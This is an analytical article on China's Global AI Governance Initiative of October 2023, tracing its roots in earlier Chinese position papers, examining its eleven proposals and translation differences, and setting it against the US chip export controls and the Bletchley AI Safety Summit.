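# China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023: launch, text and principles

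## Earlier Chinese statements on AI and the announcement of 18 October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is a short text setting out the Chinese government's views on how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. It has three introductory paragraphs followed by eleven proposals, on subjects including military AI, personal data and help for developing countries.

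The initiative is a non-binding statement of principles by one government, with no signatories, budget, secretariat or means of enforcement. Its wording is also modest. The official English text, which China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang, attached to his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), introduces the proposals with the phrase "we would like to suggest the following".

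Official documents present the AI initiative as China's alone, although China had partners for other documents at the same forum. The *Chair's Statement of the Third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that "China launched" the AI initiative and, in the next sentence, that "China and relevant partners jointly launched" an initiative on the digital economy. The ministry's *List of Multilateral Cooperation Deliverables of the Third Belt and Road Forum* (2023) includes the AI initiative as item 7 of 89, with China as the only sponsor despite the list's multilateral title. The ministry's arms control department files the initiative under "Positions" on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*.

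Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and is a main regulator of AI, briefed reporters on the initiative on 24 November 2023. According to state television's account, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, Gao called the initiative a blueprint for countries that want to discuss and write rules, and also a "solemn commitment" by China. It is unclear what China would be committing to, because every proposal begins with "we should" or "we must", where "we" seems to mean countries in general, and none includes a date or a measure for checking China's own conduct.

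By October 2023, China had been making most of the points in the Initiative's text for almost two years, at UN meetings and at a summit of emerging economies, often in the same words.

### Two position papers in Geneva

On 13 December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

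*Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out requests under eight headings. China asked countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in developing military AI and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It wanted humans to keep control of weapon systems, be able to suspend them at any time, and carry final responsibility. It also asked governments to avoid the premature use of dangerous technologies and to adopt "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning stricter or looser rules depending on a system's risk and type. China called for a "universal international regime" but did not describe one, and it proposed no ban on any class of weapon.

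Under the last heading, China asks developed countries to help developing ones strengthen their capacity to govern AI. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wants "man-made barriers" in science and technology removed. Among these statements, this is the first in which China raises this objection, and it does so again in some form in every later one. China's stated reason for including it in an arms control paper is that AI is dual-use. The same technology serves armies and hospitals, so a government that restricts it on military grounds also holds back civilian work abroad.

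The second paper concerns AI ethics in general, although China took it to the same weapons convention. It submitted the paper on 16 November 2022 to a meeting of the parties, according to Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. Almost every sentence of the operative part in the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) begins with what "governments should" do:

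- **As regulators**, they should put ethics first, write guidelines, set up ethical review and an early warning mechanism, and manage AI by tier and category.
- **Towards developers**, they should insist on human control, on explainable and traceable systems, and on checks for bias in data and algorithms.
- **Where people use AI**, they should prohibit unlawful and unethical applications, prepare emergency and compensation schemes, protect personal data and guarantee the public's right to know and to participate.

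The eighth proposal of the initiative, on ethics, is little more than a condensed version of the passage on regulators.

The phrase "exclusive groups" also first appears in the 2022 paper, in which China asked governments to oppose the building of such groups and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. China had already objected to ideological lines and barriers in 2021, and the initiative's fourth proposal combines the objections from both years in one sentence. The Chinese version of that sentence, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), keeps the word "maliciously" (恶意), while the English version omits it and so reads more mildly.

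Soon after the initiative appeared, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that most of the 2022 paper's language on fairness could have come from an American organisation. Huang thought that two points "buried" in the paper turned out to matter most to Beijing: the objection to obstruction, and the claim that each country should regulate according to its own "national conditions". That seems right, though Huang does not mention the 2021 paper, which already contains the objection to obstruction. Huang also cautions against taking the ethical language at face value, because in 2021 China had joined a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have ruled out some of its own uses of AI.

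### The summer of 2023

By then China was already regulating AI at home. On 10 July 2023 seven Chinese agencies, including the CAC, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research that never reaches the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and take steps against discrimination. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the state. Regulators can warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

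Some of the vocabulary also appears in the diplomatic papers, such as equal emphasis on development and security, and management by grade and category. The diplomatic papers omit the socialist values, and in the initiative China appeals to "humanity's common values" instead.

Eight days after the rules came out, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom had convened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the Council and cited the new Chinese rules among several policies that rely on testing AI systems. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, then offered five principles. In the English text that China's mission released, Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, put them roughly as follows:

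1. **Ethics first.** Countries should build up ethical norms and laws so that AI does not become a "runaway wild horse", each in line with its own national conditions.
2. **Safety and controllability.** People must be able to stop AI at critical moments, and "autonomous machine killing" must not occur. Leading companies should say who is responsible for what.
3. **Fairness and inclusiveness.** Developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it.
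4. **Openness and inclusiveness.** Countries, companies and researchers should cooperate under the UN, without exclusive clubs or decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic and technological ties.
5. **Peaceful use.** AI should serve development, and no country should use it to seek military hegemony or to undermine another's sovereignty.

Zhang's sharpest criticism came under the third principle. In the mission's version of his speech, he accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. The UN Security Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), has "Certain developed countries". The difference is probably because Chinese nouns do not usually mark number, but the singular is more pointed. Zhang named nobody. Huang takes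 the target to be the United States and its controls on semiconductor exports, and no other candidate is obvious. The American delegate, who spoke next, also named no country when he said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

The last of the earlier statements came from Xi on 23 August, at a summit of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in Johannesburg. The five countries had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date" within the existing BRICS Institute of Future Networks. Huang describes the study group as Xi's proposal, but Xi presented it as already settled. He asked the group to expand cooperation on AI, exchange information and help fend off risks. He also asked its members to develop governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus, "so as to make AI technologies more secure, reliable,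 controllable and equitable" (Xi, 2023, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). In the same speech, he attacked countries that gang up in exclusive groups and package "their own rules as international norms".

Eight weeks later, the line about secure, reliable, controllable and equitable AI appeared almost unchanged in the initiative's introduction. The English text begins that paragraph with "We call on all countries". The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins it with 我们重申 ("we reiterate"), which is more accurate because the line repeats an earlier statement.

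### The announcement

Xi's speech at the opening of the forum marked ten years of the Belt and Road programme and ended with eight steps that China would take to support it. The fifth step is science and technology, and most of it concerns joint laboratories, a new conference and working visits by young scientists. The speech's two sentences on AI come after these. In them, Xi said that China would put forward a "Global Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance" at the forum, and that it was ready for more dialogue on the "sound, orderly and secure" development of AI. He gave no figures for the AI initiative, though he did for other commitments: two state banks would each open a financing window of 350 billion yuan, and the number of joint laboratories would reach 100 within five years.

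The speech also included the complaint about obstruction, but did not connect it to AI. Reviewing the past decade, Xi (2023), in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, said that China opposes "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling and supply chain disruption". He added that a country which sees others' development as a threat will not develop any faster for it. These remarks could be taken as being about trade in general. China applied the objection to AI only in the initiative's own text, and by then the context was clear, since the United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before.

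The CAC published the full text in Chinese and English the same day, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Its publication by a regulator rather than by the diplomats is a small sign that the CAC was involved in AI governance. State media added the confrontational framing that Xi had left out. The headline of Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) goes on to contrast that approach with a "US blockade".

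The foreign ministry was calmer. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued early that afternoon, a spokesperson sorted the proposals under development, security and governance, and picked out a handful of core points:

- People-centred AI, developed for good.
- Equality between countries, and opposition to exclusive groups.
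- A system for testing AI by level of risk.
- Rules based on broad consensus, with UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.
- Help for developing countries.

The summary was mostly about fairness and testing. The spokesperson kept the objection to exclusive groups but left out the harder line in the same proposal, against "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The spokesperson also left out national sovereignty and military AI, which are both prominent in the full text.

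On 23 October Zhang Jun sent the initiative's text to the UN Secretary-General on China's behalf "for your reference". He asked for it to be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items, on subjects including sustainable development, biological weapons and cybercrime. The UN issued the letter on 30 October as document A/78/565. This put the initiative on the UN record but did not change its legal status, because circulating a letter involves no vote and commits no other member.

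### Why the Belt and Road Forum

China launched its AI text at a summit on railways, ports and development loans because of the audience there. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Talks about the Important Outcomes* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi counted more than 10,000 registered participants from 151 countries and 41 international organisations. Most of the leaders who came were from Asia, Africa and Latin America, including the presidents of Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan. Vladimir Putin also attended. Hungary's Viktor Orbán was the only head of government from the European Union, and no leader of a G7 country came. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was there too. At the Security Council in July, he had welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, and China's text supports discussions on such an institution.

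The forum also suited the way Xi presents his foreign policy. The ministry's spokesperson described the AI text as part of China's effort to advance three programmes Xi had announced: the Global Development Initiative (2021), the Global Security Initiative (2022) and the Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023). The most concrete link is with the Global Security Initiative. China had already offered, in a concept paper on that initiative published in February 2023, to work towards an international mechanism on AI security open to all countries, as Zhang reminded the Security Council in July.

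Naoko Eto, a political scientist at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, argues in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that the choice of forum was strategic. By launching the initiative among countries that are weak in technology, a technologically strong China could set itself apart from other industrial powers and keep its standing as a developing country. It would also show itself as an earnest supporter of economic development abroad. Eto matches China's three earlier global initiatives to the economy, the military and values, and sees the AI initiative as a bid for power in a fourth domain, science and technology. Eto finds the text short and lacking in depth, but takes its release in English as well as Chinese as a sign that Beijing wanted to reach the world quickly.

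The last point is the most persuasive, and the earlier papers support it. China had been advocating for developing countries on AI since Geneva in 2021, but to diplomats and arms control specialists. The forum let it make the same case to the leaders of those countries in person. The "fourth domain" claim is more doubtful. Eto's evidence is that Xi announced this initiative himself at an international conference, as he had the other three, whereas a data security initiative that Wang Yi unveiled in 2020 soon faded from attention. But the ministry described the AI text as serving the three programmes and did not rank it beside them, and two sentences in the fifth of eight steps would be a low-key way to launch a new domain.

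## The text and its eleven proposals

The initiative's official English text has fewer than 1,000 words and no headings or numbering. On launch day, the foreign ministry named three themes, development, security and governance, but did not list which proposals belonged to each. China's ambassador to the United Kingdom grouped them in an article for The Times on 11 November 2023. *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023) put proposals 1 to 4 under development, 5 to 7 under security and 8 to 11 under governance.

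The grouping is loose. The development group includes terrorism, military AI and foreign interference, which most readers would look for under security. The grouping also makes risk seem a smaller part of the text than some Chinese scholars think it is. In an interview reproduced in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"), Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls risk prevention the initiative's main purpose.

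The proposals often leave unclear who should act. The translator added the "we" that opens every proposal in English. In the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, most of these sentences have no subject, which Chinese grammar allows. The Chinese text mentions actors in only a few places, mainly "all countries" and "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI.

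### The three introductory paragraphs

The first paragraph presents AI as a source of "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks", without naming any risk. In the second, China asks countries to give development and security equal weight and to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from Xi's Global Security Initiative.

The second paragraph also has the phrase "open, fair, and efficient governing mechanisms", but the Chinese word translated as "efficient" is 有效, which means "effective". An international body can be efficient, in the sense of cheap and quick, without achieving much. The translation looks like a slip, since the English text uses "effective" for the same Chinese word in proposal 5, and an article from Fudan University in Shanghai also uses "effective" in paraphrasing the line.

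The third paragraph opens with "we call on" in English but "we reiterate" in Chinese. Xi's BRICS speech was one earlier statement that China could be reiterating. Another was *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from that February, in which the Chinese government offered to develop AI "governance frameworks, standards and norms based on extensive consensus". The line that introduces the proposals also differs, with "we would like to suggest" in English and 我们倡议, a plain "we propose", in Chinese.

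### Development: proposals 1 to 4

**Proposal 1** is for a "people-centered approach" to AI. Countries should develop AI for the wellbeing of humanity, on condition that they ensure "social security" and respect "the rights and interests of humanity". China also supports using AI to promote sustainable development, tackle climate change and conserve biodiversity.

"Social security" is a misleading translation, because in English it suggests pensions and unemployment benefit. 社会安全 means the safety or security of society as a whole, which is closer to public safety. Because this is a precondition, AI that endangers public safety does not meet it under the Chinese wording, even if many individuals benefit from that AI.

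*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance frameworks, takes China's people-centred principle to rank collective wellbeing above individual autonomy. The wording of proposal 1 fits that reading, since it refers to the rights of "humanity" rather than of individuals. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies traces the principle to ancient Chinese thought about the state serving the people, and says it also requires respect for individual rights. Proposal 1, which defines what AI is for, does not mention individual rights, though individuals come up later in the text, under privacy and discrimination. China does not explain who decides when the security of society and people's rights conflict.

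Under **Proposal 2**, anyone supplying AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

The English version omits two phrases from the Chinese. The first is 接受他国法律管辖, "accept the legal jurisdiction of other countries". Both versions call for a foreign company selling a chatbot in Kenya to obey Kenyan law, but only the Chinese also calls for it to submit to Kenya's legal authority. That may be the more valuable promise for a small country dealing with a large foreign company. The second is 技术优势, "technological advantage". The Chinese sentence is directed against those who exploit a lead in AI, which in 2023 meant the United States above all, while the English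 applies to anyone, including China.

China does not define manipulation or interference. If a foreign chatbot could give an accurate account of an event that local law forbids people to discuss, proposal 2 would require the supplier to prevent it from doing so, and the government could describe the answer as an attack on its social order. Naoko Eto, in the essay for the Institute of Geoeconomics, expects Beijing to defend its domestic AI rules on these grounds, as protection against foreign intervention. "Manipulating public opinion" is a separate item in the English list and might cover a government that manipulates its own citizens, but the whole Chinese sentence reads more naturally as being about other countries.

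**Proposal 3** uses the slogan "AI for good" (智能向善) and makes three requests. Countries should respect international law and align AI with "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". They should work together to stop terrorists, "extreme forces" and international crime gangs from misusing AI. All countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible about military AI.

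The text defines none of the six values, and governments disagree about at least the last two. It also doesn't define "extreme forces", another term on which governments disagree. The clause on terrorism sets up no channel for sharing information and lists no groups. The sentence on military use is weaker than China's 2021 position paper, in which China asked for humans to be able to suspend weapon systems at any time. Here China asks only for an "attitude". The text doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and the demand for human control comes later, in a sentence about R&D entities rather than armies.

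**Proposal 4** is the longest of the eleven and the most political. The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever its size, strength or social system. China calls for sharing AI knowledge and making AI technologies available "under open-source terms". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others, as well as disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

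"Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's authority. The text does not mention export controls, chips or the United States in either language. Readers easily made the connection, as Global Times did in its headline on launch day. Leaving them out lets a country endorse the principle without openly taking sides, but it also makes the principle vague. If Washington persuades its allies to adopt the same controls, they are no longer unilateral, and China would have to rely on the objection to exclusive groups instead.

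It is also unclear which groups those are. Lu lists several arrangements as too exclusive, including the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, and a task force on AI and human rights. The Initiative's wording is narrower. It covers groups formed to obstruct other countries' AI, and a human rights task force does not seem to fit that description.

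The English version omits "maliciously" from both the sentence on the supply chain and the one on exclusive groups. The English wording is therefore milder but covers more conduct. A government accused under the Chinese version could reply that it restricts sales for security reasons and not out of malice, but that reply would not help under the English version.

The equal right to develop AI is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody may interfere with a country's own efforts, or that others must sell or give it what it needs. The objections to barriers suggest the second reading, but China does not state a duty to supply. On open source, the English "we call for" is stronger than the Chinese 鼓励 ("encourage"), and neither version has an exception for dangerous systems. This is hard to reconcile with proposal 3, because terrorists can also download any model that a developer makes public.

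### Security: proposals 5 to 7

Proposal 5 comes closest to regulation. China wants countries to promote "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", practise "agile governance" and manage AI by tier and category. It also wants R&D entities to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, keep AI under human control and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

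Agile governance (敏捷治理) usually means regulating with rules that officials can issue and revise quickly as the technology changes, instead of waiting for one comprehensive law. The text doesn't define the term and states only the aim of "rapid and effective response". It doesn't explain tiered and category-based management either, and an editor added "whatever that means!" after the phrase in the version of Huang's essay that ChinaTalk published.

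For example, a company might want to launch a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor. In trials, it misses an emergency in one conversation out of 200. Proposal 5 calls for a test that reflects the chatbot's risk level, but the regulator would have to decide alone whether health advice is high-risk and whether one miss in 200 is acceptable.

A week before the launch, China's national committee for information security standards, TC260, released a more detailed draft standard for domestic services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The table compares it with proposal 5.

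| What the regulator needs to know | Proposal 5 | Draft standard of 11 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is a medical chatbot? | No tiers or criteria | Medical information services need protection suited to the risk and context |
| What should the test cover? | Nothing specified | 31 listed safety risks |
| Where are the limits? | No thresholds | No training on a data source with over 5% "illegal and unhealthy information"; answers must not contain errors |
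| Who tests, and when? | Not specified | The provider or a third party, before launch and after major changes |
| What follows from the result? | No sanction | The provider submits it to the regulator when applying to launch |

The comparison is a little unfair, since international statements of principles aren't expected to contain percentages, and even the draft standard does not specify what protection a medical service needs. But the Initiative could have listed the tiers or stated whether one country should accept another's test results, and it does neither. Progress since then has been slow. China's action plan of July 2025, included in the government's *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN commission, still only proposes to "explore" (探索) tiered management.

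The meaning of human control is just as open. For the chatbot, it could mean that a doctor approves every answer, or only that the company can switch the service off. *AI for good*, a Chinese commentary carried by Asia News Network in November 2023, connects the initiative with humanity's ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". China's UN ambassador had expressed much the same idea in July, but the initiative contains no provision for a stop button.

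In **Proposal 6**, China calls on countries to "gradually" improve their privacy laws and protect personal data when people develop and use AI. It opposes the theft, tampering, leaking and "other illegal collection and use" of personal information. The word "illegal" limits this a good deal, because it excludes surveillance that a country's own law permits. China sets no minimum standard for those laws.

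**Proposal 7** is about discrimination. Developers should avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender "etc." at every stage from data collection to use. The proposal includes no measure of bias and no remedy for people harmed by biased systems.

### Governance: proposals 8 to 11

**Proposal 8** puts "ethics first" and calls on countries to write ethical guidelines, set up reviews and accountability mechanisms, and clarify the responsibilities of everyone involved in AI. The proposal is about procedure, so a country could carry it out in full with almost any ethical code.

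**Proposal 9** concerns how countries should reach agreement. They should proceed gradually, assess risks, share best practices, involve "multiple stakeholders" and decide by consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Consensus protects small countries from rules others write for them, but it would also let any one country block a rule. China proposes no way to resolve a deadlock.

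**Proposal 10**, a single sentence, supports using technology, including AI, to control AI risks. Software that detects faked videos would be an example, though the text gives none. An AI used this way may also fail. When China repeated the idea in the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, also in the Chinese government's UN submission, it added "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision".

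In part of **Proposal 11**, China calls for helping developing countries through more representation, equal rights, opportunities and rules, and assistance to close the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. In the English wording, "efforts should be made" to provide this assistance. China does not say by whom, and it offers no money, training places or computing power of its own here.

The second concerns a UN institution. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This is a good deal weaker than proposing one, because a country can support discussions for years and then reject the outcome. The text doesn't name the institution or specify its membership rules or powers, so it could be anything from an inspectorate to an annual conference. Lu describes China as insisting on a leading role for the UN, but the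 initiative, which mentions the UN only here, does not go that far.

### Three readings of the text

Huang argued soon after the launch that China was moving from lofty ethical statements towards more concrete security policy. Part of the evidence is a change in the English translation of anquan (安全), which can mean safety, roughly protection from accidents, or security, protection from deliberate harm. Huang noticed that earlier English statements used "safety" where the initiative uses "security".

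This is weak evidence, because the Chinese word did not change and the English soon changed back. The Shanghai Declaration has the same four Chinese nouns in the same order as the initiative's introduction. The initiative's English version has "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the declaration's has "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". TC260 has been just as inconsistent. It used "security" in the English title of its October 2023 draft standard, but "safety" in the title of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which it later wrote to implement the initiative.

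More seriously, anquan also extends to politics. Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry on the term, describes a concept of national security that covers politics, the economy and culture, and whose main goal is to protect the Communist Party's rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that a Chinese standard on AI safety puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. The initiative neither requires other countries to share that definition nor rules it out, so a government that endorses "more secure" AI could be agreeing to prevent accidents, cyberattacks or dissent.

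Huang is half right on the substance. The initiative is broader than the Chinese government's 2022 ethics paper, but not more concrete. Risk-level testing, terrorism and open source are new compared with the operative part of that paper, and ethics still has its own proposal. Agile governance, tiered management, human control and traceability were already there. The older paper was more concrete in places. It included planning for worst-case scenarios, evaluation of products before use, compensation measures and a way for people to withdraw permission to use their data, none of which appear in the initiative.

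That supports Eto's complaint that the document "lacks depth". Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writing in the same collection as Lu, considers its brevity a merit and says it covers almost every area of AI governance. Eto and Li are both right, since a text this short cannot cover so much in depth. China is fairly specific about what it opposes, such as exclusive groups and supply-chain barriers, but much vaguer about what it wants countries to build.

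The third paragraph of the initiative, in the UN copy that Zhang submitted, welcomes "governments, international organizations, companies, research institutes, civil organizations, and individuals". Proposal 5 gives R&D entities duties of their own, and proposal 9 encourages "multiple stakeholders". Natorski (2025) cites that UN copy in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but wrongly says the initiative stresses that countries should be the only actors in international cooperation on AI. The American database AGORA makes the opposite mistake. It labels the Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) as applying mainly to the private sector, although most of the proposals are about laws, regulation and relations between states.

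The initiative better supports Natorski's broader argument that companies and civil society take part in AI diplomacy while states keep the final decisions. China welcomes everyone to help, but the equal rights and equal rules in proposal 11 are for countries, and no other participant gets a vote.

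## Between the US chip controls and the Bletchley summit

China launched the initiative during a little over two weeks in which several other governments also announced AI policies:

- **17 October 2023:** the United States tightened its chip export controls.
- **18 October:** Xi announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum.
- **30 October:** the G7 released a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety.
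- **1 and 2 November:** the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China and other participants agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

Given the dates, China may have timed the initiative to respond to the chip controls, to put its position on record before Bletchley, or both.

### What the October 2023 controls changed

The original controls of 7 October 2022 restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with connections slow enough to stay under the second limit. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*, the H800 had as much computing power as the banned H100 at some settings used in AI work.

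The US Commerce Department's new rules dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on "performance density", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Rhodium Group's *All In* defines performance density as a chip's processing performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. It reports that a data-centre chip needs a licence, which Washington will normally refuse, if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

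The density limit stops a buyer from replacing one banned chip with several small ones. Nvidia's A100 has a density of 6.04 and a performance score of about 5,000. Two chips with half its area and half its performance score, about 2,500 each, could do the work of one A100, but the rules would still cover them because each would have a density of 6.04. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Nvidia reads the rules as also covering the A800 and H800.

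The department also extended the chip controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It justified the package by arguing that advanced AI can "improve the speed and accuracy of military decision making".

### Was the initiative an answer to the controls?

The fourth proposal seems to respond to the US chip controls, and state media presented it that way. The Global Times article with the "US blockade" headline also reported that China's commerce ministry had condemned the new rules as "unilateral bullying tactics". Outside China, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes the objection to coercive measures as "seemingly in a nod to the US efforts".

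However, China first made a version of this complaint in December 2021, ten months before the first of these chip controls, and repeated it in 2022 and July 2023.

The launch date is also weak evidence. The foreign ministry said on 31 August that the forum would take place in October (Caixin, *China to Host Third Belt and Road Forum in October*, 2023), and gave the exact days on 11 October (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping to Attend the Third Belt and Road Forum*, 2023). China therefore did not pick the date in response to the chip rules released on 17 October. It is also hard to believe that officials drafted, cleared and translated eleven proposals overnight.

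The one-day gap probably had more to do with Washington's calendar than with the Belt and Road Forum. Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *Exclusive-US warned China to expect updated export curbs in October*, reported that US officials were aiming for the anniversary of the first controls but had not finished the technical work. The officials also wanted to avoid publishing just before a November summit in San Francisco that they hoped Xi would attend. Nothing in the report suggests that the officials were considering the forum.

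According to the same report, US officials had told Beijing around September that an update was coming, so China could have written the fourth proposal with it in mind. The public dates do not show when the proposal was written. The evidence supports only that China was objecting to a US policy it had opposed for at least a year, and that the update of 17 October made the objection topical.

### Was it meant for Bletchley?

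China knew about the summit in time to prepare for it. Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that the British government had announced China's invitation on 19 September. According to China Daily, Chinese state television said just before the summit that Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, who headed the delegation, would raise the initiative there. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* later confirmed that the delegation had promoted the initiative.

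China's use of the initiative at Bletchley does not show that it wrote the initiative for the summit. Any government would take its newest policy statement to an international meeting on the subject. Much of the text also repeats Chinese statements from before the invitation became public, and China was not certain to attend. As late as 30 October, Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw, partly because of the new chip controls.

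The summit may still have affected the timing. Launching in October gave China its own text to quote from, so that it was not just responding to a British agenda in November. This motive is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the dates fit.

### The dispute over inviting China

Some Conservatives opposed the decision by Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, to invite China to the summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, reported that Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had asked for the invitation to be cancelled. She argued that China used technology to oppress millions of people and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to what it agreed at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, an MP who wanted a tougher line on Beijing, nevertheless called the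 invitation "broadly good news", but warned that China might learn what others were doing and then go its own way.

Sunak (2023) replied in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly had argued similarly in September that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the technology.

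The government included China in some meetings but not others. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions for "like-minded countries". Forrest and Devlin had reported that Chinese officials would attend only on the first day. They attended both days, according to the South China Morning Post, but the organisers did not invite them to a session on safety and security risks. Wu also attended closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, which the organisers did not disclose at the time, as Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray noted in the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

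China was absent from the summit's most practical agreement, which was to work together on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as supporters, but not China. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) complained of a "small circle" of US allies. The fourth proposal objects to obstructing others' AI development, but an agreement among governments to test their own companies' models does not obviously do that.

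### Wu's speech and the Declaration

Wu shared the stage at the opening session with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the chip controls two weeks earlier. Much of his speech came almost word for word from the initiative. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes Wu calling for a "people-centred approach" on condition of "ensuring social security", which repeats the first proposal, including its mistranslation. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters quoted him on countries' "equal rights to develop and use AI" and on open-source technology, both from the fourth proposal.

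Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read the line on equal rights as an allusion to the chip controls, though if it was one, it was mild. Xinhua's summary of the delegation's position includes mutual respect and equality, but not the Initiative's objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures. Perhaps China preferred not to repeat them as a guest at a Western summit.

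On 1 November China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (Reuters, 2023), published in the South China Morning Post, called a Chinese vice-minister's participation a first for Western efforts to manage AI's development. The next day Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that those who had opposed inviting China, or thought agreement with it impossible, "were wrong". Agreement did prove possible, but Truss had questioned whether China would keep its word, and the Declaration contains few specific commitments against which to test that.

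### The two texts compared

The table compares the initiative with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | The initiative | The Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | "Unpredictable risks"; no separate category for the most capable models | Particular concern about "frontier" models and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
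| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | A need for "appropriate human oversight"; concern about "unintended issues of control" |
| Development | Assistance, equal rules and more say for developing countries | Support for policies that could help developing countries build capacity |
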